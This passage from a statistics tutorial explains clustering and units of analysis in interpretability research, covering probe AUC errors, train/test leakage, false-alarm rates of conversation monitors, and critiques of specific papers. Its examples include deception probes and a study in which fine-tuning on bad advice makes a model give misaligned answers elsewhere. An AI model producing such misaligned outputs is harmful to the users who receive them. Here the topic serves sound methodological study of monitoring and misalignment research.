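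A random network can also serve as a control for a trained one. The paper fitted sentiment probes to each layer of the trained BERT and to 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. The probes did better than guessing on every trained layer, but on none did they do significantly better than on the random copies. Probes that identify parts of speech did significantly better than on the random copies only in the middle layers. Probes can succeed on a random network because its activations still carry information about the words in the input.

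Comparing the trained network with random copies does not replace clustering by sequence. All of them are run on the same texts, so the comparison measures how unusual the trained network is on those texts, but not how much the result would change with new ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Treating tokens as independent is an estimation error, and presenting a latent for "wait" as a reasoning latent is a mismatch.

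A researcher can check the unit of analysis by randomly splitting conversations of a single kind into two groups and testing every latent for a difference between them. Over many such splits, a valid test at the 5% level should give significant results for about 5% of latents. If 70% are significant, the analysis is probably treating correlated tokens as independent.

### Clustered errors for a probe's AUC

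The whole-sequence bootstrap can give a standard error for a probe's AUC, but there is also a formula. Obuchowski showed in 1997 how to approximate the error in an AUC as a sum of one term per sequence. Each positive token gets a score equal to the share of negative tokens it outranks. Each negative token gets the share of positive tokens that outrank it. With M positive and N negative tokens, sequence i contributes

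uᵢ = Σ(positive token's share − AUC)/M + Σ(negative token's share − AUC)/N

where the sums cover only the tokens in that sequence. Apart from small corrections for the number of sequences, the standard error is √Σuᵢ².

*ROC analysis of clustered data with R* reproduces Obuchowski's medical example, in which two readers each assessed 65 arteries from 36 patients for disease. The first reader had an AUC of 0.984 (standard error 0.011), and the second had an AUC of 0.985 (standard error 0.010). Because both readers assessed the same arteries, the standard error of the difference was 0.0066. Treating their results as independent would have given 0.0145.

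The 95% interval for the first reader's AUC runs from 0.963 to 1.005, although an AUC can't exceed 1. The normal approximation can also put the upper limit above 1 for a very accurate probe.

### Leakage between training and test data

If a researcher divides tokens at random into training and test sets, most conversations will have tokens in both. A probe can then score well by recognising conversations.

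Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 conversations "deceptive" or "honest" by tossing a coin, and each activation has 2,304 entries. Because there are more entries than conversations, a linear probe can almost always separate the conversations' average activations, whatever the labels are. If tokens lie close enough to their own conversation's average, the probe will also classify held-out tokens from those conversations almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new conversations would be 50%. The chunk-matching test by Wang and colleagues suggests this risk is realistic, since latents carried enough information to match many chunks from the same document.

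If tokens from the same conversation appear in both the training set and the test set, the accuracy estimate itself is wrong, and a clustered standard error does not correct it. Each conversation has to go entirely into one set or the other. The researcher should also use only the training conversations to choose the layer, the latents and any other settings.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, split their data by prompt. They trained probes to estimate the probability that each token belongs to a fabricated name, date, citation or similar entity. Entities typically had about five tokens. To evaluate the probes, they gave each entity the highest score among its tokens, so their AUC compares entities rather than tokens. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama-3.3-70B.

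Entities in the same answer may still be correlated. For instance, if a model knows little about a person, it may invent several facts in one biography. The standard error of the AUC should be clustered by prompt, since the prompt is the sampling unit. The main results have no standard errors, and the error bars in a separate experiment show variation between three training seeds rather than between prompts.

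### False alarms per token and per conversation

A monitor that stops a conversation at the first alarm needs a low false-alarm rate per conversation, which researchers can't calculate from the rate per token alone. Suppose a probe raises a false alarm on 0.1% of tokens in harmless conversations of 500 tokens. It then averages half a false alarm per conversation, but the share of conversations with any false alarms depends on how much they cluster.

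| Pattern of false alarms | Conversations with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same conversation | 50% |
| Independent tokens | 39% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ = 0.05 | 6% |
| All tokens or none | 0.1% |

Clustering makes the per-token rate harder to estimate, but it also means fewer conversations contain a false alarm. In the beta-binomial case, a conversation with at least one false alarm has about eight on average.

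A rate per entity has the same limitation. The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues tested on Llama-3.3-70B caught 65% of fabricated entities at the threshold where 10% of genuine ones triggered a false alarm. An accurate answer containing 20 entities would have an 88% chance of triggering at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. Tokens outside the annotated entities could trigger more, and the AUC and recall figures for long answers don't include those tokens.

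Obeso and colleagues also measured the effect on whole answers in a question-answering experiment, where the system declined to answer if any token's score crossed the threshold. They conclude that meaningfully reducing hallucinations currently means losing about half of the correct answers.

The simplest way to measure a conversation monitor's false-alarm rate is to run the complete rule on harmless conversations and count how many it stops. If it stops 61 of 1,000 independently drawn conversations, the rate is 6.1%. Each conversation counts as one trial, so the Bernoulli formula correctly gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points.

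## Choosing the unit when sequences are themselves related

Counting each sequence as one trial is correct only if the sequences are independent draws. They are not independent if a researcher samples ten answers to each prompt, writes fifty prompts from one template, or cuts a book into hundreds of context windows. Web text also contains many near-copies of the same page. In these cases, the sequence is too small a unit, and a standard error clustered by sequence will usually be too small.

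### The cost of a higher level

Researchers should cluster at the highest level that they sampled independently and want to generalise over. Suppose they write 50 prompts from each of 20 templates. If the claim covers only those templates, they can cluster by prompt and measure each prompt's residual from its own template's rate. If the claim covers requests of this kind in any phrasing, the templates are the sample, so there are 20 clusters rather than 1,000.

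The calculation hardly changes. The researcher sums the residual totals of all the sequences in a cluster before squaring, and does not need to treat the lower levels separately.

A three-level formula shows the cost. Take J prompts with n responses each and m tokens per response. Write a for the correlation between two tokens in the same response, and b for the correlation between tokens in different responses to the same prompt. Then

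Var(firing rate) = bσ²/J + (a − b)σ²/(Jn) + (1 − a)σ²/(Jnm)

Adding tokens shrinks only the last term, and adding responses per prompt shrinks only the last two terms. Suppose the 1,000 conversations of 500 tokens from the earlier example, with a firing rate of 2% and a = 0.05, are really ten responses to each of 100 prompts, with b = 0.02.

| Unit treated as independent | Standard error (percentage points) | Effective sample size |
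|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.02 | 500,000 |
| Response | 0.10 | 19,300 |
| Prompt | 0.21 | 4,300 |

A 95% interval clustered by response would contain the true rate only about 65% of the time. Although b is smaller than a, it adds more variance because each token shares its response with 499 other tokens and its prompt with 4,500 more in other responses. Collecting 100 responses per prompt instead of ten would raise the effective size only to 4,900, since it cannot exceed J/b, or 5,000. Using a thousand prompts with one response each would give an effective size of 19,300.

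If b is zero, clustering by prompt only adds noise to the standard error, about 7% with 100 prompts and 24% with ten.

Near-duplicates are harder to group because nobody has labelled them, but they often matter less. If every page in a corpus of ten million had nine near-copies, a random sample of 1,000 pages would contain, on average, fewer than one pair of copies. Copies are more likely to appear together in a sample of consecutive pages from one website, or in one that includes most of a small corpus.

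### Generations, prompts and paraphrases

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied how training a language model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers in others. In the statistical appendix, Nadaf uses the prompt as the unit of inference, averaging within each prompt before averaging across prompts, and resampling prompts, not answers, in the bootstrap.

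| Experiment | Generations | Distinct prompts | Generations per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers accompanying a test of the first training step | 5,200 | 8 | 650 |
| Interventions on the model | 2,100 | 83 | 25 |
| Training on several fields at once | 670 | 52 | 13 |

Nadaf warns that treating generations as independent shrinks the standard error by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of generations per prompt, which would be about 25, 5 and 3.6 in the three experiments. The standard error shrinks this much only in the worst case, when all answers to a prompt get the same verdict (ρ = 1).

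The figure of 650 also combines thirteen versions of the model, each of which answered the eight questions 50 times. For any one version's rate, the worst-case inflation is √50, or 7.1. The published intervals for the twelve fine-tuned versions, which come from resampling questions, are 1.7 to 3.5 times as wide as the Bernoulli formula would give, with a median of 2.7. That suggests a typical ρ of about 0.15, although eight questions are too few to measure it well.

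For the 670 generations, Nadaf had not kept the individual verdicts and so calculated the interval as if there were 52 independent answers. The model trained on bad data from four fields gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, with an interval from 16.7% to 40.2%. Nadaf describes this interval as conservative. If ρ were 0.15 here too, it would run from about 21% to 33%, which would exclude the 15.4% average for models trained on one field. (That average has its own uncertainty.)

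Nadaf also writes that the choice of unit leaves the point estimate unchanged, but this is true only if every prompt has the same number of answers. In the intervention experiments, eight prompts had far more answers than the other 75. One baseline rate in those experiments is 27.7% when each prompt counts equally and 23.0% when each answer counts equally.

One set of analyses departs from the appendix's own rule. Nadaf edited the model's weights in several ways to see whether this would remove the misalignment, and calculated the results from 195 rows that represent only 75 prompts. A second set of 120 rows represents only 24 items. Nadaf tested whether one edit reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character. Calculated by row, the interval for this difference lies entirely inside a band of ±0.4 standard deviations that Nadaf had fixed in advance,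 which would show that any difference was small. Calculated by prompt, the interval extends outside the band, so the result is inconclusive. Nadaf reports both results and accepts the inconclusive one.

Even the prompt may be too small a unit in this study. The appendix defines a cluster as a prompt and its paraphrases, but a breakdown by category lists five clusters for each of six questions. That matches the original wording plus the two to four paraphrases that Nadaf wrote for each question. So 30 of the 75 clusters appear to be versions of six questions.

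This could weaken one of the main results. Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers, both for insecure code and for the same code presented as teaching material. The push from insecure code was stronger in 27 of the 30 clusters from the six questions but in only 25 of the other 45. Counting each question once would reduce the average difference by 39% and leave 51 clusters. If questions vary about as much as the original clusters did, the difference would be about 2.2 standard errors from zero instead of 4.3.

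### Attention heads within a layer

Parts of a model can also be related to one another. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and LLaMA-2-7B has 32 in each of its 32 layers. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, asked whether retrieval heads, which copy facts from far back in a text, have larger query weights than other heads. (Query weights help determine which earlier tokens a head draws on.)

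Heads in a layer share their inputs, so Bayram used a layer-clustered permutation test, which shuffles the labels "retrieval" and "other" only among heads in the same layer. In LLaMA-2, the 42 retrieval heads had weights 0.47 standard deviations larger than those of the other heads. A t test that treated all 1,024 heads as independent gave p = 0.000007, but the permutation test gave p = 0.43. The difference remained significant in two other models, but in opposite directions. Retrieval heads had smaller weights in Qwen2.5 (p = 0.0003) and larger ones in OLMo-2 (p = 0.0001).

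Confounding explains the LLaMA-2 result better than pseudoreplication, the explanation Bayram gives. If shuffled differences were centred on zero, only about 0.3% of them would be as large as the real difference of 0.47. Since 43% were, the shuffles must typically produce a difference close to the real one. This is possible because shuffling keeps the number of retrieval heads in each layer the same, which preserves any difference between layers. LLaMA-2's retrieval heads therefore seem to be mostly in layers where all heads have large weights. The test is still useful for checking whether retrieval heads differ from other heads in the same layer.

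The fourth model, LLaMA-3.1, had a p-value of 0.9998, meaning that almost every shuffle gave a larger difference than the real one. Bayram counts this as no effect, but the model's retrieval heads probably have smaller weights than other heads in their layers. A correlation of −0.15 calculated within layers supports this. When layers differ, a two-sided version of this test should measure distance from the average shuffled difference, not from zero.

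### Sixty-four copies of one token

Perfect correlation is rare in natural text, but synthetic data can have it by construction. In Godey and Artzi's SpamLang task, each training sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated at every position. In *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, Murugan (2026) tested what the repetition contributes by training a simple model without context to map each symbol to a fixed partner, so that it couldn't succeed by copying its input.

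With four draws of each symbol, the final loss was 4.4455 whether the sequences had one token or 64, even though the longer sequences raised the token count per symbol from 4 to 256. Murugan then held the count at 128 tokens per symbol. A model trained on 128 one-token sequences per symbol reached 100% accuracy, while one trained on two 64-token sequences per symbol reached 26.6%.

In the largest version of the original experiment, each symbol occurred about 300 times but in only about 4.9 independently drawn sequences. Murugan argues that this shortage of independent sequences could explain a failure that Godey and Artzi attributed to the model's output layer.

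The parallel with sampling error is inexact because each symbol always has the same partner, so a new draw of it adds no new fact about the mapping. The extra draws helped because they contributed more to training. Murugan also cautions that repeated positions can affect a model that uses context. But for a firing rate measured on such sequences, the sequence remains the sampling unit, whatever the model does with the later copies.

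### Words and documents together

Tokens are nested within responses, and responses within prompts. Other groupings cross, as when a researcher places the same 20 positive and 20 negative adjectives in each of 50 texts to compare a latent's firing on the two kinds. Two tokens can then share a text, an adjective or both.

Herbert Clark described the danger in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), a critique of psychology experiments. Psychologists usually allowed for variation between the people they tested but not between the words they used, so their results could generalise to other people but not to other words. In the example, suppose firing rates vary between adjectives of the same kind with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 20 adjectives per group, the choice of adjectives alone gives the difference between groups a standard error of 3.2 points, however many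 texts the researcher adds.

Running one test over texts and another over words does not solve the problem, because each ignores the other source of variation. Clark recommended combining their F statistics, which for two groups are squared t statistics:

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

If the test over texts gives F = 8 (p = 0.007) and the test over adjectives gives F = 6 (p = 0.02), min F′ is 3.4 and p is about 0.07.

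Two-way clustering applies the same idea to standard errors. *Robust Inference with Multiway Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2011) sets out the general method. The researcher adds the variance clustered by text to the variance clustered by word, then subtracts the variance clustered by both, because pairs of tokens that share both a text and a word have been counted twice. The table shows residual totals for 300 tokens from three texts and three adjectives.

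| | glad | kind | brave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Text B | 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Text C | 0 | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Total | 8 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

The squared totals sum to 114 for the texts, 104 for the adjectives and 74 for the nine cells. Without small-sample corrections, the standard error is √(114 + 104 − 74)/300, or 4.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when clustering by text alone. A real analysis would need many more texts and words.

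Clustering by word is necessary when the researcher chose the words and the claim extends to other words. A firing rate in running text does not require it, because the researcher samples documents and the words come with them. A latent may fire on half of all occurrences of "the", but new documents will contain "the" about as often, so the word adds no uncertainty beyond the differences between documents.

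### Models and training seeds

More text makes a measurement of one model more precise, which is enough for a claim about that model alone. A claim about the effect of a training method generalises over training runs, so the variance of the estimate includes the variance between runs divided by the number of runs. More text doesn't reduce that term, and a researcher with only one run can't estimate it.

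For comparisons between training runs, Nadaf therefore adds a term for variation between seeds to the bootstrap over prompts. This variation was small, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in log-probability units, while the interval for the main comparison implies a standard error of about 1.7. In the autoencoder comparison described earlier, seeds mattered more than documents. Researchers can't know which case applies until they have trained several models.

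Murugan treats each seed as one observation. In a small language model, halving the number of dimensions in the gradient passed back from the output layer raised the loss on held-out text by 0.059, with a 95% interval of 0.017 to 0.101 from five paired seeds. Murugan had used one of those seeds to choose the learning rates. Without that seed, the interval is −0.005 to 0.111.

Bayram repeated each measurement with three seeds, which changed the test texts but not the model. The difference for OLMo-2 was 0.50, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The measurement is therefore repeatable on this copy of OLMo-2, but the difference could vary much more if the model were retrained.

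Checkpoints saved during one training run don't count as separate runs. Bayram examined 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 and found that the number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first two trillion training tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold. The checkpoints show that rise in detail, but they all come from a single run, and Bayram notes that the abruptness of the rise may depend on that run's data and training settings.
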